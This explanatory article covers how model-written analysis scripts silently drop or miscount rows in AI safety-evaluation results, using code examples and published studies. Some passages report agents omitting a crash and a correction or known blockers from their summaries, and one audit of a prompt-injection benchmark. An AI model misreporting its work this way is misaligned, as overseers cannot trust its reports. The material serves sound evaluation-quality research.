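# Silent data loss in language-model-written analysis scripts

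## What silent data loss is and how it changes a score

Silent data loss is the removal of data from an analysis with no error, no warning and no mention in the reported result. Statisticians and programmers knew about the hazard long before language models existed. It is particularly relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers and safety researchers compare language models by their test scores, often a single percentage per model, and sometimes ask a language model to write the script that calculates the percentage. Such a script can discard a tenth of the data, run to the end and print a believable percentage based only on the rest.

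### From a list of requests to a percentage

An evaluation is a test for an AI system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes it as two steps, giving the system an input and then applying grading logic to its output. In practice, there are several more steps between the input and the published score, and data can disappear at most of them.

The test begins with a list of items. An item is one question, request or task, such as a request for help with making a weapon in a safety evaluation. Software sends each item to the model, sometimes several times because a model's answers vary. Each try at an item is an attempt, and each attempt should have one row in the final table of results. A run is one execution of the evaluation, with many attempts under one configuration of model, settings and instructions. Anthropic calls an item a "task" and an attempt a "trial". In *Inspect*,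 an open-source evaluation framework that the UK government's AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs, an item is a "sample" and a repetition is an "epoch", so an attempt is one sample in one epoch.

During the run, the software writes the model's inputs and outputs to a file called a log. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, an Inspect log holds each sample's input, output, target answer and score, some aggregate results, and a status for the whole run: "started", "success" or "error". The Institute tells analysts to check that status before they use the results. However, a status of "success" does not mean that every attempt finished, because Inspect can be set to continue a run after individual attempts fail.

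A grader then judges each response. The grader may be a simple program that searches the response for a certain string, or a second language model that writes an assessment in prose, from which a script must extract the grader's decision. The extracted or directly reported decision, such as "harmful" or "harmless", is the verdict. An unscored attempt is one that has no verdict, for any reason. For example, the API (the interface through which software sends requests to the model) may have returned an error, leaving no response to judge. An attempt can also go unscored because the script could not extract a verdict from the grader's text, which is called a parse failure.

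Finally, a script turns the log into a table, counts the rows of interest and divides. For safety evaluations the result is often a harmful-response rate, the share of attempts in which the model gave a response that the grader judged harmful:

harmful-response rate = attempts with a harmful verdict ÷ denominator

Most of the problems start with the denominator, which is the number of attempts the script divides the count by.

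When the requests are attacks, meaning attempts to trick or push a model into misbehaving, the same quantity is called the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people routinely use it to argue that one system is more vulnerable than another or that a fix has made a system safer. The rate also depends on what is counted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the success rate over individual attempts and the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, which is a much easier standard for an attacker to meet. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that evaluators state which of the two a percentage refers to. The two are equal when there is only one attempt per request.

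Some developers publish the complement, the rate of harmless responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a "harmless response rate" of 94.67% on single harmful requests sent without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), against 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The harmful-response rates are therefore 5.33% and 3.66%. On a test of 400 attempts, that gap would be about seven responses, so a small number of lost rows could create or hide it.

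Inspect calculates averages itself, so an analyst could copy the score from the log. But comparing several models, breaking results down by type of harm or drawing a chart usually requires another script, and a language model is a natural choice to write it. The Institute supports this practice by referring users of coding agents, in its guide, to a plugin that teaches the agent to read logs and analyse results.

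### How an empty cell shrinks the denominator

An unscored attempt usually appears in the results table as a missing value, an empty cell in the verdict column. This value is written as NaN in pandas (the standard Python library for tables), NULL in the database language SQL, and NA in the statistical language R. If the script never created a row for the attempt, the attempt does not appear at all.

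Software handles missing values differently depending on the operation. In ordinary arithmetic they spread, so an unknown number plus one is still unknown. But pandas' *Working with missing data* notes that operations that reduce a column to a single number, such as the mean, skip missing values by default. The programmer can change this with the skipna option, according to the pandas reference page for the mean. Suppose a script codes a harmful verdict as 1 and a harmless one as 0, and the column for three attempts holds a 1, a 0 and an empty cell. pandas gives a mean of 0.5 because it divides by two instead of three, and it prints no message about the attempt it left out.

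Inspect does something similar but keeps a record of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* describes a run of four samples, in which one answer is correct, one is incorrect, one sample has a scoring error, and one has grader output from which the software cannot extract a verdict. If the run continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, which is one correct answer out of two. Beside the score, the log lists two scored samples and one unscored sample. It records the scoring error separately, in a field of the affected sample, so an analyst who checked only the count of unscored samples would miss one of the two absent verdicts.

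### Crashes, disclosed exclusions and wrong values

A crash also loses data, but nobody mistakes it for a result, because the script stops with an error message and leaves no percentage to publish. Somebody then has to look for the cause. Inspect likewise aborts the whole run by default at the first error in any sample, unless the user has set it to tolerate more. This is a nuisance when a run takes several hours, which is one reason to relax the setting.

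In a disclosed exclusion, the analyst removes rows and tells the reader. For example, the analyst might write, "Of 400 attempts, 48 had no verdict and are not in the rate." A reader who thinks this was a poor decision has the information needed to object. The same line of code can produce a disclosed exclusion or a silent loss, depending on what the analyst writes beneath the number. Inspect's accuracy of 0.5 comes with the counts. A script that copies the 0.5 into a chart but leaves the counts in the log makes the loss silent.

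A script can also record wrong values in rows that are still present. If it searches the grader's text for the word "harmful" and finds it inside "not harmful", it records a harmless response as a harmful one. The score is wrong, but the table has as many rows as before, so counting them would not reveal the mistake. Both this kind of mistake and silent data loss are what *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls silent errors, meaning plausible but incorrect outputs with no explicit indication of failure. In silent data loss something is missing, so a count can detect it if somebody knows what the count should have been.

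### Two models and 400 harmful requests

An invented example shows the effect on a comparison. A team has 400 harmful requests and sends each of them once to model A and once to model B. A grader model reads the responses. The logs contain the following:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts sent | 400 | 400 |
| API error | 12 | 0 |
| Grader output without a readable verdict | 36 | 4 |
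| Verdict: harmless | 308 | 336 |
| Verdict: harmful | 44 | 60 |

So A has 352 verdicts and B has 396. The team asks a language model for a script that compares the harmful-response rates, and gets something like this, where `harmful` is 1, 0 or empty:

```python
df = pd.DataFrame(attempts)
df = df.dropna(subset=["harmful"])
print(df.groupby("model")["harmful"].mean())
```

The second line deletes every row without a verdict. The third computes 44 ÷ 352 for model A and 60 ÷ 396 for model B. The team reports harmful-response rates of 12.5% and 15.2%, which makes model A look safer by almost three percentage points.

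The second line drops data explicitly, but without it the script would still print the same two numbers, with no visible sign of an exclusion, because the mean in the third line also skips empty cells. The result is also the same whether the 12 API errors entered the table as rows with an empty cell or never entered it.

The result leaves out 48 of A's attempts (12%) and 4 of B's (1%), so the two models' scores no longer describe the same 400 requests. The scores also don't show what the 48 missing attempts contained. In 36 of them, the log has a response from A but no readable verdict, so the response could be a refusal or detailed help with the harmful request. In the other 12, the API call failed and there may be no response to read. Whether A would still score better if all 400 attempts counted depends on what we learn or assume about these cases.

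Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a descriptive statement about the attacks an evaluator tried from the evaluative claim that one system is safer than another. They are mainly concerned with comparisons across different attacks and different definitions of success, but the distinction also applies to silent data loss. "Of the 352 responses with a verdict, 12.5% were harmful" is a true descriptive statement about model A. Concluding that model A is safer than model B also requires assuming that the missing attempts would not have changed the comparison, and a team that does not know they are missing cannot examine that assumption.

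### Why a clean run does not reveal the loss

A script that finishes without an error shows only that the computer could carry out each instruction. Dropping rows and averaging over the remaining cells are both valid instructions, and the software can't detect that the team meant to report on 400 attempts unless someone has written that number into the script. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out that a database query written by a language model can run successfully and still answer the wrong question, and that such failures "look like normal completions". They also describe cases where the model's written explanation describes one treatment of the data but the query it ran applied another. A script's accompanying explanation is therefore weak evidence about which rows the script kept.

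Like the clean run, the result gives little sign that data is missing. An analyst might check the logs after seeing 0% or 95%, but 12.5% is a plausible score for a reasonably well-behaved model. Recomputing 44 ÷ 352 by hand only confirms the arithmetic. The people who read a score often can't reconstruct it, a problem that Dutta and Moharir raise for business users and compliance reviewers and that also applies to anyone reading a safety report. A percentage doesn't show its denominator. A reader who saw "44 of 352" and knew that the team had sent 400 requests would notice the gap at once, but 50 harmful responses out of 400 would also give 12.5%.

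## What studies of model-written analysis code have found

The comparison of models A and B was an invented example, but language models have also lost data in real analyses. In 2026 several research groups gave models real datasets and compared the results with existing human analyses. Some of the models' scripts dropped rows without a warning. Others kept every row but gave a wrong answer because the model had miscoded a value or used the wrong formula.

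These studies provide well-documented cases and some evidence about what makes silent errors more or less common. They don't show how often model-written scripts lose attempts from safety evaluations. The data came from medicine, government records, finance and other fields, and none of the researchers tested scripts that analyse safety-evaluation logs. Most also did not count lost rows separately from other errors.

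### Wrong answers with no sign of failure

The largest count comes from Yan and colleagues, who audited a data-analysis agent called DS-STAR. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as opening files and running code, over many steps. DS-STAR examines the data files, writes code and repeatedly checks its plan against the results, which gives it some protection against mistakes. The researchers ran it with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,054 tasks with known answers from three benchmarks: KramaBench (104 tasks, which required finding the right files in a large mixed collection), DA-Code (500 tasks) and DABStep (450 tasks about financial data).

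DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of the 1,054 benchmark tasks. In 405 of those 580 runs (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no failure. These silent errors occurred on 38% of all tasks. Everyday requests may be easier than benchmark tasks, in which case the share would be lower in ordinary use. However, the audit covered only runs that scored zero, and runs that earned partial credit can also contain silent errors.

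Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error one main category out of five: selecting the wrong data, transforming data incorrectly, making a calculation mistake, producing the wrong kind of output, or relying on data that the agent had invented or could not support. Lost rows don't have their own category. A filter that excludes too much would presumably count as a selection error and a faulty merge as a transformation error, but both categories also include mistakes that lose no rows, so the figure of 405 is not a count of lost rows.

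The same team built a system called RADAR to reduce silent errors. The agent has to submit each step in a structured form that names the tables and the operation. RADAR records each step's output, including the number of rows, and checks later steps against those records. For example, suppose RADAR has a complete list of the values in a country column, and the list contains only "USA" and "Canada". If the agent then tries to select rows where the country is "United States", RADAR rejects the step and returns the values that do exist. It does this only when the list is complete, because a value absent from a preview could still appear further down the table.

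With RADAR and the same language model, silent errors across the 1,054 tasks fell from 405 to 289, a reduction of 28.6%. The number of tasks without any delivered answer also fell, from 84 to 24, so the reduction did not come from answering fewer tasks. Among delivered answers, transformation errors fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while selection errors fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect that a merge has no matching column much more easily than it can detect that the agent selected only some years for a question about all of them. RADAR leaves that kind of interpretation to the language model.

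The researchers then removed parts of RADAR to see which mattered. Without the runtime checks, and the feedback and automatic repairs that go with them, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. In a separate test, they kept the checks but removed the opening stage, in which RADAR finds relevant extracts from the source files and passes them to the agent with a note of where they came from. Silent errors then rose to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR made. The checks clearly helped, but knowing what was in the files before it began helped the agent at least as much. Both results come from the team that designed RADAR and used a single language model, so an independent replication would be valuable.

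### A missing year and 184 missing eyes

One error that Yan and colleagues illustrate is a case of silent data loss. An agent without RADAR merged two tables with an inner join, which keeps only rows whose key appears in both tables. The join succeeded, but one year of data disappeared. RADAR runs a diagnosis when a join returns no rows, but that would not have been triggered here because the other years remained. On the same task, an agent using RADAR inspected the data, and the recorded output showed that a year was missing, which led to a repair.

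Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital documented a loss in more detail in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026). They used a public dataset on 7,802 eyes treated for a form of macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. An earlier team had published an analysis of these data along with its script, so the researchers could check every number against it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 through three interfaces: Chat, a conversation; Code, which writes and runs scripts on the user's computer; and Cowork, which has the most freedom to choose its own methods. They tried each interface with three prompts that gave the model different amounts of guidance, and repeated each combination three times, for 27 runs in total.

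In nine of the runs, the model received a description of three medical outcomes, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The reference analysis of that outcome included 5,978 eyes. All six Chat and Code runs included 5,794, which is 184 (about 3%) too few. One of the three Cowork runs also included 5,794, and the other two matched the reference.

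The researchers traced the loss in the six runs to a strict inequality. A condition such as `x > 10` rejects a row whose value is exactly 10, whereas `x >= 10` keeps it. Both are valid code, and their results differ only for values exactly on the boundary, which 184 eyes in this dataset had.

The Chat and Code versions, run three times each, gave the same count all six times because the model made the same choice in every run. Repeating an analysis can expose only mistakes that vary between runs, so an analyst who took the agreement as confirmation could have missed a consistent mistake. To check the count, the analyst needs a number from outside the script, such as the number of eyes in the source data that meet the written criteria.

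When the researchers asked for the number in separate sessions without the data files, the model gave the correct published figure, 5,978. Its scripts still produced 5,794, and its summaries reported that number. No step in the workflow compared the two figures.

The medical results did not reveal a problem either. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in all 17 runs that finished, whether or not the run had lost the 184 eyes. The loss was nearly harmless in this case, but a reader would have needed the reference analysis to know that.

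In another nine runs, the researchers gave the model a detailed plan based on the methods of the original publication. One run failed completely. They write that all eight completed runs reached the reference number of eyes, but their table lists 5,978 for seven of them and 5,809 for the other. So explicit criteria mostly fixed the boundary error, at least on a dataset that someone had already cleaned by hand.

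### Missing files and missing names

The clinical runs could be checked against a reference to see which count was right. Omissions are harder to judge when the request leaves the choice open, as Cui and Alexander (2026) found in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*. They gave one task to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and whether the model received the instructions all at once or in five stages. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

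The data were 3,718 records of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, in 12 yearly files from 2013 to 2024. A script had to combine the files and mark an appointment as a reappointment if the same person had held the same position in the same organisation before. It then had to calculate each organisation's reappointment rate for each year and use a regression to test whether the rate was related to the number of appointments.

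Some scripts left out files. A missing file removes that year's appointments and, given how the task defines a reappointment, can also change the results for later years. If a script omits 2013, a person appointed in 2013 and again in 2014 looks like a new appointee in 2014. The 2014 row still appears, but its reappointment rate is too low.

Missing organisation names caused a less obvious difference. About 1.5% of the records, or roughly 56, had no organisation, and each row in the regression represented one organisation in one year. A script that kept the empty name as its own group added a row for every year with such records, while a script that dropped the records lost those appointments. With an average of 17 organisations a year, the regression had about 200 rows, so this choice could change the number of rows by up to 12, or about 6%. The effect could exceed 1.5% because each group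 took up one row regardless of how many appointments it contained.

Cui and Alexander checked that the output files had the right columns, the right types of data and values within a plausible range, and almost all the files passed. A table that should have 200 rows can pass such a check with only 190. Most attempts, like a human analyst's work, found no statistically significant relationship. But the estimated slopes differed in size and even in direction, and a few attempts gave results that an analyst could have reported as significant. The precision of the estimates also varied, which Cui and Alexander think may be because cleaning left different numbers of rows.

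Cui and Alexander don't call all of these differences errors. Their instructions resembled what a manager might tell a junior analyst and did not say how to treat a missing organisation, so either choice may be defensible. Dropping the records becomes silent data loss when the person reading the regression has no way to know. The models also wrote their code without seeing any results, and Cui and Alexander note that an agent able to inspect its output and try again might behave differently.

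### Extra rows and wrong values

A script can also produce too many rows. In another example from Yan and colleagues, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying how to match their rows, so the software paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. RADAR rejected the same kind of merge before it ran, and the agent then matched the entries by rank.

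In a larger example from the clinical study, a script had to divide each eye's history into time intervals, with one row per interval. The reference script, written in R, produced 35,949 rows. In one Cowork run, the model used Python instead, divided the histories too finely and produced 83,088. The extra rows made the analysis look better by raising concordance, a measure of how well the statistical model ranks patients, from 0.749 to 0.867, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers say that nobody could have detected the mistake from the output alone.

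This was also the run with only 5,809 eyes, 169 fewer than the reference. It had more than twice as many rows as the reference, so it would have passed a check that the table had at least 35,949 rows. Duplicate rows could hide missing attempts in a safety evaluation in the same way, so an analyst would have to count distinct attempts as well as rows.

Miscoded missing values are harder to find because they may not change any count. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), Nixon, Wright and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The models had to prepare data from Next Steps, a study that has followed a group of people in England since they were about 14. The 20 tasks required 102 variables in total, and each model tried every task three times. The team compared the results cell by cell with a dataset prepared by experienced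 researchers.

Gemma 4 E4B never produced a usable dataset, which was an obvious failure. Of the other models, Gemma 4 31B completed the most tasks in full (75%) and Ministral 3 14B the fewest (38.3%). Ministral still created 95.4% of the required variables, so its datasets looked nearly complete, but only 55.1% of the variables it created met the researchers' standard for accuracy, compared with 86.2% for Gemma 4 31B.

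Nixon and colleagues then used the datasets from these two models in six simple regressions. Gemma's data gave exactly the same coefficients as the human-prepared data in all six. Ministral's data gave the right coefficient in only two. The errors were largest in the three regressions that predicted income at age 32, in pounds:

| Comparison | Human-prepared data | Gemma 4 31B | Ministral 3 14B |
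|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White vs Black African | 54.2 | 54.2 | 165 |
| In paid work at 19 vs other | −38.6 | −38.6 | 10.6 |
| Male vs female | 46.1 | 46.1 | 38.0 |

Ministral's script marked certain missing incomes as 1, which looks like a real answer, instead of −1. Because of this single wrong code, people whose income was unknown could enter the analysis as if they had reported one, and the result for paid work changed direction. The script ran without warnings. This error is close to the opposite of silent data loss, since it could add people to the analysis rather than drop them.

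Missing values were a weak point even for the best model, Gemma 4 31B. When the researchers left them out of the comparison, the share of its variables that met the standard rose from 86.2% to 94.4%. More than half of its inaccurate variables therefore failed because of how the script coded missing data, which is also the step where rows tend to disappear.

Jamie Twiss ran a much smaller test for *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), a guest article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that referred to a column that did not exist in the table. The task was deliberately impossible, since no change to the code could supply the missing data. The older versions tended to point out the missing column or add a check for it. Twiss complained that newer assistants more often produce code that runs without errors but is subtly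 wrong. A script that fills the gap with other values keeps all its rows, so this failure would produce wrong values rather than lost rows. OpenAI has released newer models since, so the test is best read as an observation about the versions available in January 2026.

### Problems that agents leave out of their reports

An analyst who doesn't want to read the code may rely on the model's summary. In the clinical study, the summaries nearly always matched the numbers in the execution logs, so copying errors were rare. But a summary that correctly repeats the logged count of 5,794 eyes doesn't show that another 184 are missing.

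One model's summary gave accurate numbers but was misleading about where they came from. The model had planned to treat eyesight as a continuous measure, but its script treated it as categorical and crashed. The model then corrected the analysis, ran it again and summarised the new results without mentioning the crash or the correction. Someone who checked the original script would have been reading code that did not produce the reported numbers. The researchers advise users to confirm that the summary and the script belong to the same log.

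OpenAI has found omissions of this kind in newer models. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", where a blocker is something that prevents the model from doing its work. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, according to the overview that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

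OpenAI was testing reports of work in general, and the result does not show that either model drops rows from tables. It is relevant because a file that an agent can't open is also an obstacle, and one that causes data loss. For example, an agent that has to combine 12 log files might fail to open one and calculate a score from the other 11. Unless it mentions the problem, the user won't know to look for the file, and the loss is silent even though the agent had the information needed to disclose it.

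### Possible causes

People make these mistakes too. Nixon and colleagues cite research that found coding errors in a quarter of the economics and political science papers it covered. None of the studies here compared how often people and models lose rows on the same task, so they can't show that models are worse. They contain some evidence about why models make silent errors, along with a good deal of conjecture.

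The best evidence concerns requests that leave out details. In the clinical study, the boundary error nearly disappeared when the researchers supplied a full plan. Nixon and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced their detailed prompts with brief ones. GPT-OSS-20B, the best model on the brief prompts, got 63.1% of its variables right, compared with 79.3% on the detailed prompts. Part of that drop may come from reasonable choices that differed from the human researchers' choices. Cui and Alexander suggest that vague instructions may be one reason their results differed, but they did not test a more specific prompt.

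Detailed instructions did not prevent every error. In the clinical study, the full plan instructed the model to leave the number of injections out of a formula and explained why, but the model included it anyway in most of the completed runs. The researchers think that models follow instructions to include something more reliably than instructions to leave something out. This conjecture is based on a few runs of one model, but it is a reason for caution if an evaluation plan contains an instruction such as "do not drop attempts without a verdict".

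Library defaults, such as pandas skipping empty cells when it computes a mean, are another plausible cause, because a model that writes ordinary code will follow them. None of these studies measured how many errors came from defaults, for example by repeating a task with software that stops at missing values. Defaults can't explain every case, since a comparison that the model wrote into the script dropped the 184 eyes.

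Models may also favour code that finishes. Developers often train models on programming tasks with automatic tests, and a script that stops with an error about missing data might earn less reward than one that returns an answer. Twiss's test and OpenAI's result both fit this explanation but don't establish it, because neither compared models with different training. The clinical researchers similarly suggest that their model put completing the script ahead of checking it. In the original runs, it never tested whether the data met the assumptions of its statistical methods, but it did so in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers later asked explicitly.

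## Data lost while logs are loaded and answers are parsed

If a script never opens the file that holds an attempt, or skips the attempt while reading the grader's text, the results table has no row for it. Searching the table for missing values won't reveal the loss, because there is no empty cell to find. The analyst has to catch these losses earlier, in the code that finds the logs, reads them and extracts the verdicts.

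### Files and pages that the script never opens

A script usually begins by listing the log files. A language model that has seen one log called `logs/run1.json` might write this:

```python
paths = glob.glob("logs/*.json")
```

The pattern matches only `.json` files directly in the `logs` folder, so it misses logs in subfolders such as `logs/model_b/` and logs in other formats. According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Inspect has written `.eval` files by default since version 0.3.46, and a folder can hold both types. A team that updated Inspect halfway through a project could get a table containing only its older runs. A partial match is more dangerous than no match, because a script that found no files would probably crash or print an empty result.

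The Institute advises analysts to read logs through Inspect's own functions instead. By default, the function `list_eval_logs` finds both formats and searches subfolders, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* reference page.

A script can also lose data when it fetches logs from a server. Many web services return long lists in pages, for example 100 records at a time, with a code for requesting the next page. If there are 400 attempts, a script that sends only one request gets a valid response containing 100 of them. The first page may not resemble the rest. If the service sorts by item number and the first 100 items all concern chemical weapons, the script will report the rate for chemical weapons as the rate for the whole test. A round number of rows, such as exactly 100 or 1,000, may mean that the script fetched only part of the data.

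A filter on run status can remove hundreds of attempts at once. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes*, a guide to turning logs into tables, gives this example:

```python
logs = list_eval_logs("logs", filter=lambda log: log.status == "success")
```

The filter is sensible because an unfinished run may cover only some of the items. Suppose, though, that a team runs model A three times and one run stops with an error after 390 of 400 attempts. The filter discards all 390, so A's score is based on two runs instead of three. Without the filter, the table would include the 390 attempts but not show that ten are missing. Either choice can be reasonable if the analyst knows about the failed run. UK AISI's *inspect log* page describes a command that lists logs by status, which an analyst can check before deciding. Another command on the page excludes samples in a finished log from its metrics, so even the score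 stored in a log may cover fewer attempts than the run did.

Inspect has some protection against reading incomplete data, but a script can turn it off. One function for reading samples raises an error if the run did not succeed, unless the script sets `all_samples_required=False`. The functions that build tables stop when they encounter a missing field, unless the script sets `strict=False`. They then return the table together with a list of errors. A language model trying to get past an error message could choose either option, and it could also discard the list:

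```python
evals, _ = evals_df("logs", strict=False)
```

Python programmers conventionally use the underscore for a value they intend to ignore. Here it holds the only notice of what went wrong.

### Runs that stop early

UK AISI's *Handling Errors* distinguishes two ways a run can fail. In a runtime error, something such as an unreliable API fails during the evaluation, but the program still shuts down in an orderly way. The log has the status "error" and contains every sample that finished. In a crash, the process stops suddenly, perhaps because the computer ran out of memory or lost power. The log keeps the status "started" and may be missing finished samples that Inspect had not yet written to the log file.

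Inspect also stores samples in a temporary database during the run, and `inspect log recover` can combine this database with the incomplete log. However, Inspect keeps it for only three days after the process exits. An analyst who opens the folder a week later may find a readable log with fewer samples than the model completed. Restarting the run would repeat the missing samples, but a script that only analyses the log can't recover them. The number of samples at risk depends partly on how many run at once. The UK AI Security Institute warns that with 100 simultaneous connections and 100 samples, an interruption may leave very few recoverable samples.

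When a run crashes, Inspect by default marks the samples still in progress as cancelled, so that a later retry runs them again. If the same few samples hang each time, this can go on forever, so the option `--incomplete-action error` permanently records them as errors instead. If every expected sample then has a final result, the log's status becomes "success". A run that crashed can therefore pass a filter for successful runs even though some of its attempts have no verdict. Users can set a limit with `--incomplete-max`, such as 10% of samples, above which Inspect will not close the log this way.

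### How many errors a run tolerates

Inspect's `fail_on_error` setting controls how many failed attempts it will accept before it declares the whole run a failure. For 400 attempts, the choices that UK AISI describes work out as follows:

| Setting | Result with 400 attempts |
|---|---|
| `True` (the default) | Stops at the first error |
| `5` | Tolerates up to 5 errors |
| `0.1` | Tolerates up to 40 errors |
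| `False` | Tolerates any number of errors |

In the invented comparison of models A and B, A had 12 API errors. With a threshold of 0.1, the run would have finished with the status "success" but only 388 responses.

Inspect doesn't score the failed samples, but it prints a warning in the terminal and shows another in its log viewer. Someone who later runs a separate analysis script may never see either warning.

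Refusals can also add to the number of errors. If a provider's content filter stops a response, Inspect normally continues and scores whatever the model or agent produced. With the `fail_on_refusal` option, Inspect treats the blocked response as an error and ordinarily gives the sample no score. In a safety evaluation, a grader would presumably have judged many of these blocked responses harmless, so this option can remove harmless attempts from the denominator. The `score_on_error` option instead scores samples despite their errors, if the scorer can work with what the model had produced by then.

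### How retries can shift a result

Inspect can automatically retry failed attempts to avoid losing them. The `retry_on_error` option sets how many times to retry a sample before treating it as failed. Retrying works well when the error is unrelated to the item or the response, as with a brief network failure.

UK AISI warns that retries can cause "distribution shift", meaning that the attempts in the results are distributed differently from those the evaluator meant to sample. In its example, an agent has a bug that only certain inputs trigger. Inspect would try those inputs more often than the others, which could give them a higher chance of success. For instance, an agent that crashes whenever it takes a wrong turn gets another chance to take the right one, while an agent that takes a wrong turn without crashing is not retried.

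The effect can be large in a safety evaluation. Suppose an agent receives 100 harmful tasks, refuses half and starts work on the other half. A bug crashes the program four out of five times when the agent starts work. The first pass produces 50 harmless verdicts, 10 harmful verdicts and 40 errors. If Inspect retries each error up to three times, and the agent is equally likely to refuse or start work each time, the expected totals are about 81 harmless verdicts, 16 harmful verdicts and 3 errors.

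The harmful-response rate among scored attempts is about 17% with or without retries, although the agent started work on half of the tasks in the first pass. Without retries, an analyst would have seen the 40 errors and had a reason to doubt the 17%. Retries replaced many of the crashed attempts with refusals, so the table looks almost complete.

UK AISI recommends checking whether retried samples have significantly different results from the rest. Inspect stores the original errors in a field called `error_retries`, which helps with this check. The comparison is only a partial test because the inputs that trigger errors might have produced different results anyway. An analyst could also calculate the score with every retried attempt counted as an error, to see how much the result depends on the retries.

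When a user retries a whole run, Inspect writes a new log, keeps the old one and reuses the samples that had finished, according to the UK AI Security Institute. A script that reads both logs counts the reused samples twice. If it then removes duplicates by keeping the first copy, it may keep a failed attempt and delete the successful retry.

Inspect matches the old samples to the new run by their identifiers. When a dataset has no identifiers, Inspect numbers the samples in order, which doesn't work if the order changes. Inspect detects its own shuffle function and does not reuse samples in that case, but it can miss other ways of shuffling. Suppose samples 1 to 300 of 400 finished before an interruption, and the retry puts the items in a new random order. Inspect would run only the items now numbered 301 to 400. On average, 75 of those would already have been tested, and 75 other items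 would never be tested. The new log would still have 400 rows with 400 different numbers, so the analyst would have to count distinct inputs to find the gap.

### Repetitions that overwrite each other

When a run tries each item several times, a script can lose the repetitions by storing results in a Python dictionary, which holds one value for each key:

```python
results = {}
for a in attempts:
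    results[a["item"]] = a["verdict"]
```

With 100 items and four repetitions, the loop reads 400 verdicts and keeps 100. Each new verdict for an item overwrites the previous one without a warning, as is normal for a dictionary. If the log lists attempts in the order they finished, the loop keeps the verdict from the slowest attempt at each item. Slow attempts often have longer responses, so the kept verdicts may not be typical.

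The damage also depends on what the team wants to measure. Suppose each attempt independently has a 10% chance of producing a harmful response. After the overwriting, the estimated share of harmful attempts would still be about 10%, though less precise. But the share of items with at least one harmful response in four attempts should be about 34%, and the script would report about 10%.

The key has to identify the attempt rather than the item:

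```python
results[(a["run"], a["item"], a["repetition"])] = a["verdict"]
```

The run belongs in the key because two models usually answer the same items, and one model's verdicts could otherwise replace the other's. In the tables UK AISI describes, the key columns are `eval_id`, `id` and `epoch`.

### Attacks that never reached the model

Sometimes an attempt has a row, a response and a verdict even though the attack was never tested. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a file. The test software had to insert each attack text, or payload, into the agent's simulated environment, but it did so only when a free-text field describing the data source matched one of four strings in the code. Otherwise, it inserted nothing and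 reported no error.

Only 4 of the 43 payloads reached the environment. The software still ran the other 39 scenarios with whatever default content was there and counted each one as an attack trial, so the number of rows would have matched the 43 planned attacks. The earlier team had saved only overall percentages, not a record of each scenario, so a reader could not have discovered the problem from the results. Finding it required comparing the source code with the data.

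To repair this loss, the evaluator has to deliver the payload and run the scenario again, because rescoring the existing records can't show how an agent would have responded to a payload it never received. Shaw therefore reports how many payloads were lost and does not estimate a single resulting error in the attack success rate, since that error would vary by model. Shaw did use rescoring to correct a different defect, in which the scorer counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a particular tool, even if the user's legitimate task required that tool. Rescoring was possible there because the records contained every tool call and its arguments. When Shaw applied a stricter definition to the records of 258 attack runs, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

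Shaw's replacement software gives each payload an exact address, such as a named file or the position of an email, and stops before the run if the address doesn't exist. It also rejects payloads placed where the agent's task would never lead it to read them. The agent may still not read a payload that was delivered. In one test with all 43 payloads in place, the model opened the relevant content in 41 scenarios. An evaluation log should therefore record both whether the software inserted the payload and whether the agent reached it. The audit covered one benchmark, so it doesn't indicate how often other security tests have this defect.

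### Verdicts that the script cannot read

Evaluators often ask the grader to give its verdict in JSON, a text format with named fields, such as `{"verdict": "harmless"}`. A short loop can then read the field:

```python
rows = []
for a in attempts:
    try:
        verdict = json.loads(a["grader_text"])["verdict"]
    except json.JSONDecodeError:
        continue
    rows.append({"item": a["item"], "verdict": verdict})
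```

If the grader adds a sentence before the JSON or omits a quotation mark, `json.loads` raises an error. The script catches the error, and `continue` skips to the next attempt before the last line adds a row. A programmer might write this to keep one bad output from ending a long analysis. In the invented comparison, this code could drop all 36 of model A's attempts with unreadable verdicts.

A pattern search can lose verdicts without any error to catch:

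```python
match = re.search(r"VERDICT: (harmful|harmless)", text)
if match:
    verdicts.append(match.group(1))
```

When the grader writes "Verdict: harmful", the search finds no match because the capitalization differs, and the script adds nothing to the list of verdicts. That list is now shorter than the list of items. If the script later pairs the two lists with Python's `zip` function, every verdict after the gap goes to the wrong item, and `zip` by default drops the leftover items at the end without a warning.

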